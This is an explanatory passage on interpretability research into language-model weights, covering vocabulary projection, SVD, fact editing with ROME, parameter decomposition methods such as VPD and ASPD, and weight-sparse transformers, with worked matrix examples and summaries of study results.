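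Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, projected the rest of GPT-2's weights onto the vocabulary too, including the neurons' input weights. For about 5% of neurons, the top 100 words for the input weights and the top 100 for the output weights overlapped by at least 15%. The examples they published came from this group and had topics such as months or organs of the body.

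They also compared two copies of BERT, an older language model, that had learned from the same data but started from different random weights. They could see no relation between the layers of the two models in the raw weights. They then projected both sets of weights onto the models' shared vocabulary, which provided a common reference, and each layer of one model tended to match the same layer of the other. One would expect this if the two models had learned similar things in differently rotated streams.

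The method can describe a concept only through tokens associated with it. It also treats every layer's output as though it went straight to the unembedding, but early layers mostly add information for later layers to use, which may be why their neurons are harder to read this way.

### The main directions of a matrix

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. Take this matrix:

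W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), tripling anything in that direction, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These are its two parts, with strengths of 3 and 1, and any other input is a mixture of the two directions. For example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the output is (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (2, 1). Each part of this matrix has the same input and output direction, but in most matrices the two differ. Rotating the residual stream rotates the directions with it and leaves the strengths the same.

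Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space. They applied SVD to the output-value products of attention heads in the part that processes pictures, and wrote each output direction as a mixture of a few text phrases, without showing the model any pictures. The strongest direction of one head was a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds". For another head, it was "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

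The phrases look consistent partly because the algorithm is biased toward phrases that resemble those it has already picked. Gentile and colleagues therefore measured how well each mixture reproduced the original direction. They also strengthened or weakened individual directions in the weights, which changed how the model handled the corresponding concepts.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* does something similar with the hidden layers of GPT-2 models. It treats each input direction as a detector and the matching output direction as its effect. But SVD finds the directions in which a matrix has a large effect, which may not be the ones that matter to how the model works. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares trained matrices with random ones and finds signs of learning among the weakest directions as well as the strongest. SVD also doesn't give unique directions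 when two singular values are equal. For example, the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] leaves every input unchanged, so any two directions at right angles are equally valid.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how well such directions describe what a matrix does when Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, processes Wikipedia articles. In a middle layer, each of the main directions of the hidden layer's output matrix accounted for only 1.5 percentage points more of the layer's output than a random direction did. When they split the matrix into blocks of 512 neurons and applied SVD to each block, the figure rose to 12.2 points. However, the order of neurons in a file is arbitrary, so a block of 512 neighbours isn't a natural part of the model. Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that people can name the directions they found.

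### Does editing a fact show where it is?

If a fact has a definite place in the weights, researchers should be able to change it there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method for doing this. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of editing a model so that it completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England".

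ROME treats the second matrix of a hidden layer as a memory that returns an output for each input. It finds the input that the matrix receives for "Emmanuel Macron" and an output that would lead the model to say "England". Then it adds a correction to the matrix so that this input gives that output. Finding the input and the output requires running the model, so ROME tests a claim about the weights but doesn't read the fact from the file.

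The matrix W from the last example shows how the correction works. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1). Adding 4 to its lower left number, which gives [[2, 1], [5, 2]], changes that output to (2, 5). The input (0, 1) still gives (1, 2), but (1, 1), which partly overlaps with the edited input, now gives (3, 7) instead of (3, 3). ROME's correction is designed to keep such side effects small.

The edits work in only one direction. After ROME changes the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the model still gives its old answer to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in", and changing that requires a second edit. A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved would change both answers, so ROME edits something closer to a link from one phrase to another than to a belief. A later method, MEMIT, extends ROME from one fact at a time to many.

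A method called causal tracing determined where ROME edits a model. It adds noise to the embedding of the subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers correctly. It then restores the original activations in one place at a time to find where this brings the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers had a large effect, and edits there succeeded, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers.

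*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where causal tracing placed a fact was a poor guide to the best layer for editing it. A successful edit shows that a change in one place is enough to alter the answer, but a change in another place might have worked as well or better.

The six-weight network shows how this can happen. It gives 10 for the input (3, 1), because its neurons have activations of 2 and 4 and its output weights are 1 and 2. Someone who wants 12 instead can raise the first output weight from 1 to 2, or the second from 2 to 2.5. Both edits work, and neither shows that the 10 was stored in the weight that changed. Their results differ only on other inputs. For (1, 3), the first edit leaves the answer at 8, while the second changes it to 10.

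Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a similar point about edits to activations. They worked out how to find the best possible edit at a given place in a model, then did this at random places. Some of these edits changed the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit at one place is little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded there.

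Editing is therefore a weak test of where a fact is stored. Switching off heads, as Elhelo and Geva did, is a somewhat better test, because it shows that the model depends on those heads to name capitals, but not on randomly chosen ones.

### What further training changes

Comparing a model before and after further training avoids some of the trouble with rotation. The second version starts from the weights of the first, so the number at a given position normally has the same role in both files. Subtracting one file from the other leaves only what the new training changed.

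Dar and colleagues trained the last three layers of a small GPT-2 model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. The results often included words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Someone who had only the weights from before and after training could have guessed that the training was about reviews.

The words appeared in the weights that read from the residual stream (the query, key and value matrices and the neurons' input weights) but not in the weights that add to it. This fits a model that learned to detect praise and criticism because its task was to classify reviews, not write them. Dar and colleagues found the difference curious but didn't test an explanation.

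Gentile and colleagues used SVD to study how CLIP changed when it learned new tasks. Further training mostly strengthened or weakened existing directions and shifted them slightly towards the new subject. A list of the concepts in the original CLIP would therefore still be largely correct for the new version.

Weight differences can also help show when in training a model acquired a behaviour. Developers train a chatbot in several stages, and if they keep a copy after each one, researchers can compare the copies to look for the stage that produced the behaviour. In *SVD and VPD*, bigsnarfdude (2026) applies SVD to such differences in a model with 13 billion weights, and argues that studies of activations usually miss when a behaviour arose because they examine only the finished model.

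### Splitting a matrix without any text

SVD gives directions that involve almost every neuron and every dimension of the residual stream. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a matrix W into simpler parts by replacing it with a product of two matrices, A and B, in which most numbers are zero. Each part reads from a few inputs and adds to a few outputs, so researchers can trace its connections more easily.

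A × B has too few numbers to match W exactly, so the method needs a rule for where the errors go. Yan and colleagues normally run the model on a small amount of text and keep the errors small for the activations that occur. Their zero-data version uses only the weights file and matches the numbers in W as closely as possible.

They compared the two versions on a matrix from GPT-2, allowing A and B together a quarter as many nonzero numbers as W. The zero-data version was closer to the original matrix, with a relative error of 36.6% compared with 41.5%. But the version that had used text preserved the model's predictions better, because the zero-data version was accurate partly in directions that rarely occur when the model runs.

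The zero-data parts still helped show which parts of GPT-2 a task depends on. But Yan and colleagues had to run the model on examples of the task to rank the parts, and they needed text to find out what the parts respond to. For instance, they examined six of the parts that help GPT-2 choose a number greater than an earlier one, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

The method also depends on the coordinates the file uses for the residual stream. Rotating them throughout the file would leave GPT-2's behaviour the same, but a part that adds to three dimensions before the rotation might add to hundreds afterwards. The method could therefore find different parts in an equivalent file.

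Developers can avoid this problem by training a model with most of its weights held at zero from the start. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies models like this, which have tens of thousands of nonzero weights. An automated system explains when a single weight matters. The explanation passes the test if removing the weight makes the model worse on the inputs the explanation describes and makes no difference on the others. So a single weight can have a meaning if training leaves few enough of them nonzero. However, according to Yan and colleagues, such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

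### Strong connections that real text never uses

Nonlinear layers are a major reason researchers can't just multiply all the matrices of an ordinary model together. Suppose one token contributes 2 to a neuron's sum and another contributes −3. Alone, they would produce activations of 2 and 0. Together they give a sum of −1 and an activation of 0, so the first token's effect disappears. This can't be predicted from a table of single tokens, and a table of all combinations would be impossibly large.

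The difficulty depends on the type of layer. In a bilinear layer, the program computes two sums for each neuron and multiplies them, without applying a function such as ReLU. Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs, so a table of input pairs describes the layer completely. Most large models use other designs. Neurons in Gemma 2 2B, like those in Qwen3-32B, have two sets of input weights. Manvi and Tajreen found that one of the two matrices failed their tests when they took it straight from the file, but passed after they adjusted it using average activations from real text.

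Even where multiplication works, some of the strong connections it finds are unused, as Turner and colleagues described. Suppose a neuron for opera adds (1, 0) to the stream, and a neuron for tractor repairs reads from it with the weights (0.8, 0.6). Their product is 0.8, which looks like a strong link. But if the repair neuron also has a large negative bias, it may become active only when several signs of tractors occur together, so opera alone would never activate it.

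Ameisen and colleagues used real text to filter out such links, but this can also hide real mechanisms that the text doesn't trigger, such as the extra neuron in the altered six-weight network.

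## Can the weights be split into separate mechanisms?

Multiplying matrices from a model's file shows which connections are possible, but not which ones the model uses on real text. In parameter decomposition, researchers try to write the weights as a sum of components that each do one job, such as passing on the fact that a character is female. They run the model on a large amount of text to decide how to divide the weights. Other researchers train new models with so few nonzero weights that people can follow the connections directly.

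### Components that read one direction and write another

The building block is a rank-one matrix, written UVᵀ, which comes from multiplying every number in a vector U by every number in a vector V. For U = (1, 0) and V = (2, 1), the result is [[2, 1], [0, 0]]. Multiplying this matrix by an input x gives U scaled by the dot product of V and x, so only the part of x along V affects the output, which always lies along U. For x = (1, 0), the dot product is 2 and the output is (2, 0).

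The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] is the sum of [[2, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 2]]. It is also the sum of [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] and [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], which is the split that singular value decomposition gives. There are infinitely many other splits, so the sum alone doesn't determine which split, if any, matches how the model works.

Singular value decomposition also can't give more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Suppose three neurons read opera, tractors and chess from a residual stream with two dimensions, as in the earlier example. Their weights form a matrix with three rows and two columns, so singular value decomposition gives at most two parts. Parameter decomposition can give three components, one for each concept. On a text about opera, the other two components each contribute −0.5 to their neurons, which ReLU turns into zero, so removing those components wouldn't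 change the neurons' outputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues train components to add up to the original weights. The model should need only a few of these components on any input, and removing the others, completely or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each component should also be as simple as possible, because otherwise the whole model could count as one component.

### Why "in any combination" matters

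Suppose someone splits the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] into components and adds two invented ones, A = [[5, 0], [0, 0]] and B = [[−5, 0], [0, 0]]. A and B cancel, so the components still add up to the original matrix. For the input (1, 0), the matrix outputs (2, 1), and removing both A and B leaves that output unchanged. A test that removed all the supposedly unneeded components together would therefore not detect the invented ones. But removing only B changes the output to (7, 1), and removing half of B changes it to (4.5, 1), so a test that tries different combinations would detect them.

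A decomposition could pass the weaker test even if it had nothing to do with how the model works. For each text in a collection, someone could make a component that produces the right output for that text, and mark it as the only one the model needs there. One last component would contain the remainder, so that all the components add up to the model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is a lookup table of the texts. It fails the stricter test, because leaving on the components for other texts ruins the output.

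The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If ten components account for the output on one text and twelve others do so on a second text, a model with all 22 should give roughly the right output on both.

### From APD to VPD

The first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. Each of its components could span every matrix in the model, so each took as much memory as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, replaced these with rank-one components that each belong to a single matrix. Researchers can afterwards group components that tend to be active together. SPD tests components by removing random amounts of the ones the model supposedly doesn't need. Random trials can easily miss a rare combination that breaks the model, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the most damaging combinations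 in their version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

In VPD, a second network estimates how much the model needs each component at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program can remove all of a component that scores 0 and none of one that scores 1. Training adjusts the components and the second network together. It penalises changes in next-token probabilities, both for random removals and for the worst ones the search finds. It also penalises differences between the sum of the components and the original matrix, as well as high scores, so that the model needs few components per token.

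A further penalty applies to components that the model needs on many tokens. Suppose one component reads (1, 0) and is needed only for recipes, another reads (0, 1) and is needed only for contracts, and both write (1, 1). Their sum reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 1), so it is also a rank-one matrix. Merging them wouldn't increase the number of components needed for any one text, but the merged component would serve two unrelated purposes. The further penalty favors keeping them separate.

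### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues published their results online in May 2026. They trained a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, then decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and hidden layers. They left out the embedding matrix, which contains more than half of the weights, so the decomposition covers about 28 million weights. They allowed 38,912 components, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 per token, or about 2%.

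They used the model's loss on new text to measure how much of its ability the components capture. They also calculated the "pretraining compute recovered", the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Components the program uses | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
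| Unneeded ones removed in random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those scoring above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those scoring above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 3.02 instead of 2.71 means that the model's probability for the correct token is typically about 27% lower. The original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training. The difference seems moderate in terms of probability but large in terms of training, because the loss falls more slowly late in training. The last 18% of the compute lowered it by only about 0.01.

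Few studies report this measure. In one that does, an OpenAI team replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million entries, and recovered about 10%. VPD recovered a similar or larger share while replacing nearly all the layers' weights, but in a far smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better on the same model.

The decomposition did much worse when the search for damaging combinations ran for longer. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. If the original model were certain of a token, the altered model would give that token a probability of 44%, 2% and about one in 90 billion, respectively. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded components can therefore destroy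 the model's predictions.

Perfect resistance to this search may not be desirable, though. Thousands of unused components can each have a tiny accidental effect, and a long enough search can find a combination whose effects add up. Ruling out every such combination could mean rejecting a good description of what the model normally does. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough, but they think their decomposition should have more.

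### Are the components better than transcoders?

VPD's components, unlike transcoders, are parts of the model's own weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the hidden layers with either VPD's components or transcoders, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders, as is usual, to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained and tested both methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, but it performed better when the test differed from the training.

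VPD's clearest advantage is that it avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several entries. When the researchers varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This suggests the number of components VPD uses reflects something about the model, not just the researchers' settings.

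The components are less stable. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same model twice from different random starting points. They matched each component to its closest counterpart in the other run and compared their directions on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.48 for the directions the components write and 0.51 for those they read. Some of this difference is harmless, because a mechanism that needs two components can be split in many equally good ways, as with [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Still, not every component should be treated as a uniquely correct part of the model.

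### Mechanisms that span several attention heads

Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention components usually spread across several heads, although researchers often study one head at a time. In the second layer, one query component and one key component are active on almost every token. Together they make heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Removing the query component sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it. Someone looking for a single "previous token head" would have found one but missed the rest of the mechanism in the other heads.

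Another query component in that layer responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". The model usually needs this component only if a word like "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is a problem". Two key components respond to such words, and the heads attend to the earlier word when the verb is also present. The mechanism sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

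### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components the model needs for this one prediction and found 150. They then traced the largest contributions backwards from "her" and found two main paths.

One path starts at "princess". Two components in the first layer process the word, and the second responds to women's names and text about women, though also to some scientific writing. In the last layer, attention carries this information to "lost", where an output component makes "her" more likely. Removing that output component from the original model changed the top prediction to "his". The attention reaches "princess" because it is the previous word, not because it names a person. The other path starts at "lost", where components in the third layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun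 more likely.

Six components from these paths are enough for the model to predict "her" with a probability of 89.5%. This is higher than in the original model, which is suspicious because a faithful explanation should also reproduce the probability the original gives to other words. When the search chose which of the other components to leave on, it lowered the probability of "her" to below 0.05%. The six components promote "her" but can't counteract the parts of the model that favour other words. With all 150 components kept, the search lowered the probability only to 44.3%.

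The prediction of the closing bracket after "<u, v" is an even clearer example. The original model gives ">" a probability of 54.7%, but only 1.5% without the second layer's attention outputs at that position. When the researchers ran only the components they had selected for this prediction, the probability stayed near 100% even without those outputs. Someone who relied on that test would wrongly conclude that the second layer's attention doesn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects a large fraction of research that looks for small circuits inside networks.

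The same analysis of "The prince lost" found 160 components, 95 of which also appear in the princess example at the same positions. The components that carry femaleness are missing from the prince example. Given the princess prompt but only the six main components from the prince example, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

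The researchers don't claim to understand all 150 components. Their diagrams show only how much each component contributes to another on a particular prompt, which isn't enough to calculate the model's answer. That would require describing how the components combine inside the neurons and the softmax function, which they have only begun to study.

### Changing a component by hand

If a component does one job, changing its output direction should change how the model does that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon, such as ":)" or ":D", as the surprised face ":o". Making "o" more likely after every colon would have made its predictions worse in other text, since colons have many uses.

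They found several components in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly ever to the same character elsewhere. They picked one and replaced its U with a multiple of the direction that raises the score of "o". The component's readings on emoticons are negative, so they used a negative multiple. For example, if the reading is −4 and the new U is −3 times the "o" direction, the component adds 12 times the "o" direction to the stream.

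The edit worked as intended, with some side effects. Small corrections to the same matrix, trained on examples of the desired behaviour, served as a comparison. A correction trained on ten examples caused less disturbance than the manual edit in text near emoticons, but more in text generally. One trained on 947 examples caused less disturbance in both.

This is good evidence that the component is involved in completing emoticons, but not that manual editing is the best way to change a model. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately picked an easy case, because the model seemed to have a few components used only for emoticons. They think such edits could be useful when there are too few examples to train on, or when people need to understand what an edit does.

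### Decomposing only one ability

Researchers may care about only part of what a model does. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore developed a targeted version of the method, which finds only the components a model needs for a chosen set of texts. Running the usual method on those texts alone doesn't work well. The resulting components have the right effect on the chosen texts but arbitrary effects on everything else, because nothing in the training constrains those other effects.

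The targeted version also trains on ordinary text. For each matrix, one large catch-all component holds everything the small components don't cover. The catch-all is always on for ordinary text, but on the chosen texts the program may remove any part of it, so the small components have to produce the right output without it. In a toy model with 100 known mechanisms, the method found exactly the three that process the chosen inputs.

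Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied it to the four-layer language model from the VPD work, using texts in CSS, a language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 components. A model with only these components predicted CSS roughly as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. For English and every other programming language they tried, the divergence was at least 2. On English, the reduced model mostly predicted "the".

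They also worked on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting embeddings. Python programmers usually load the libraries numpy and pandas with the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found 248 components for these two lines, including some that affected only one of them. They swapped the output directions of two pairs of matching components. The edited model wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed.

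This is stronger evidence than a successful removal, because the components weren't trained to be swapped and the researchers could predict the result. They also chose the two pairs beforehand and tried no others. But a short, fixed phrase is an easy case. A fact about a person or place can appear in many wordings, and the model may retrieve it in several ways.

The components also depend on which texts the researchers choose. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 components for the two import lines, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same lines. If two components are always active together on the chosen texts, the method can merge them, even if they do different jobs elsewhere. It can also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to give the right answer, the training favours keeping only one, and the other ends up in the catch-all. Vigouroux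 and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition. Missing a backup would be a serious problem for anyone trying to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, because the backup would remain.

### Using activations to divide the weights

VPD evaluates components mainly by the model's final output, so in a deep model the effect of a change has to pass through many layers before training can use it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) instead compares the components' combined output with the output of the matrix they come from. Its method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), also learns a set of concept directions in the activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Each component belongs to one concept and is active only on tokens where that concept is active.

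They tested it on one matrix from each of three models. The largest model was Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, and they used an attention output matrix from its layer 17. To measure whether a component has a recognisable function, they gave a language model four passages that activate that component and one that activates a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

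| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD did no better than guessing on the larger models, even with settings that should have favoured it. Cao and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, so another team might get better results from VPD. ASPD's lead over the transcoder is less consistent, as the two did about equally well on Qwen-3-8B in this test.

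They also removed components linked to a chosen concept and compared the change in that concept with the change in others. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as selective as removing random components, while the transcoder's were 2.5 times as selective. Without this adjustment for random removals, the two methods were almost equally selective, at 0.053 and 0.050. On Gemma 2 2B, the transcoder had the higher ratio.

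ASPD is easier to apply to large models partly because it has fewer requirements. Its components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and its training doesn't check that inactive components can be removed in any combination. The components therefore describe how the matrix behaves on typical activations, but they provide less assurance that the model has no other important mechanisms in the same weights. Cao and colleagues tried adding requirements like these to related methods and got mixed or worse results.

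They decomposed only one whole model, GPT-2 small, splitting 72 matrices into 442,368 components. They then looked for a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 has to answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. In the known mechanism, some attention heads detect the repeated name, and later heads stop the model from attending to it.

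ASPD found components that match these steps, although its training used no information about the mechanism. Removing one pair of components from a later head's query and key matrices greatly weakened the attention pattern that normally suppresses the repeated name. This is a useful check because earlier work had established what the answer should be, but it doesn't show how easily researchers could find a mechanism nobody had described.

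### Training a model with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's weights easier to understand during training, rather than decompose them afterward. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

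The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, replacing the activations of the removed parts with their averages. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark, single or double, has to match the opening one. In the first layer, one neuron has a positive activation for both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit has nine connections. The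 model can still do the task after setting everything else to its average value, but removing these few parts ruins its performance.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. The quotation circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think someone could find a circuit like this from the weights alone, without examples of the task. They expect that to be difficult for a circuit that closes lists, because its parts have about 1,500 connections in total.

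The list circuit determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. If each open bracket counts as 1, two in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give only 0.01. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would make the model write too few closing brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence for the researchers' explanation, because they hadn't used these texts to find the circuit.

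The main drawback is the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute mentioned earlier, which applies to both training and running these models. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero also makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to use the method to explain one fully.

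Researchers have suggested using sparse models to help explain ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment on a different task.

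### How many single weights make sense?

Gao and colleagues examined circuits for particular tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* instead studies when single nonzero weights from the hidden layers matter in any text. For each weight, a program sets it to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then generates up to 100 short candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

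To test a rule, the program keeps the weight on only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies undoes 0.0009 of that increase, and restoring it only elsewhere undoes 0.0001, the rule scores 0.9. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that applied to every token would get a perfect score for any weight.

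The researchers tested the rules on text the language model hadn't seen. They used one of OpenAI's sparse models, two models trained on simple stories (one sparse, one ordinary), and Pythia-70M, which is also an ordinary model. The stricter test required a weight's average score over ten new samples to be reliably high.

| Model | Weights passing on one new sample | Weights passing the stricter test |
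|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the study's abstract, 12% to 31% of the weights in a sparse model have a single short description. The share depends on the test and on which language model writes the rules, and the choice of language model can change it by up to about 30 percentage points. The difference between sparse and ordinary models is more reliable, because it appeared with all four of the language models used to write the rules. The weights that affect the loss most were the most likely to pass the test, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models did.

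Looking at single weights can show more than looking at neurons. One neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its input weights increase its activation for these verbs, while others reduce it for verbs of thought, such as "believed".

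But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation. They also refer only to nearby tokens, so they can't express ideas like "this sentence is about a person". This limit probably makes some weights look less interpretable than they are. For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Many of the other weights may have functions that no short rule of this kind can describe.

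### The gap to large models

None of these studies divides all the weights of a large model into components and shows that the components account for what the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 28 million weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than 6,000 times as many, and Kimi K3 has trillions. ASPD was applied to a model with 8 billion weights, but it split only one matrix, which contains about 0.2% of them.

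More compute might not be enough. Researchers can check a decomposition of a toy model against mechanisms they already know, but Vigouroux and Sharkey note that they would have no known mechanisms to check against in a frontier model. Gao and colleagues expect that explaining complex behaviour connection by connection would produce enormous circuits, which people might need AI systems to interpret. They acknowledge that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

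## How much of a large model has been deciphered?

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring how much of a model they understand. They can count neurons, weights, prompts or correct predictions, and the published shares range from less than 1% to about 90%. The table shows four of these shares, each from a different model.

| What researchers counted | Share | Share of what | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
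| Neurons with one main job | about 90% | neuron poles in Cammarata's preliminary audits | Qwen3-32B |
| Weights with a short description | 0.4% | hidden-layer weights, under the stricter test | Pythia-70M |
| Behaviour that the needed components reproduce | 11.8% | the original model's training compute | the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed |
| Prompts with a satisfying account | about 25% | prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

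Averaging these figures makes no sense because they measure different things. The last figure is based on the researchers' own judgement of whether a graph gave them insight. The 11.8% covers components that a program separated, whether or not anyone can say what they do. The 0.4% comes from an ordinary model. In the sparse model that OpenAI trained to be readable, 15% of weights passed the same test.

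The percentage also depends on how researchers calculate it from the loss. One common measure, "loss recovered", compares the loss when a substitute replaces part of a model with the loss when that part's output is set to zero. The model in the third row had a loss of 2.71, or 2.94 with only the needed components. If zeroing the layers raised the loss to 10, the components would recover 7.06 of the 7.29 points, or 97%. Yet the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training.

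Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that many people outside the field didn't realise how much sparse autoencoders degraded a model's predictions. Putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually left the model predicting like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. By this measure, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda agreed in a reply but noted that converting loss into compute is difficult, since researchers first have to find out how the loss of comparable models falls with compute.

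### Labelled neurons and unexplained calculations

A label describes when a neuron is active, but the model's answer also depends on how later weights combine that activation with others. In the six-weight network, the first neuron could have the label "how far x1 exceeds x2, if at all" and the second "the sum of x1 and x2". Both labels are exact for positive inputs. For the input (3, 1), the network outputs 10 if the output weights are 1 and 2, but 8 if they are 2 and 1, even though the labels are the same.

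A large model has far more connections than neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, but about 11 trillion pairs in which a neuron in one layer could affect a neuron in a later one. Most of these effects are probably negligible, but Turner and colleagues found that the weights alone don't show which ones a model uses. Neuron labels also leave out the attention heads, which contain about a third of GPT-3's weights.

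Even a complete set of labels could be too large to use. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading their labels at one per second would take more than three days, and the reader would then have a list of active concepts but no explanation of how they produced the token.

Reverse engineering a network involves splitting it into parts, describing what each part does and checking the descriptions. Good neuron labels would be major progress on the first two steps. But a 2024 post in Transformer Circuits Thread listed five hurdles that would remain after progress on superposition, and placed the work of understanding the network after all five.

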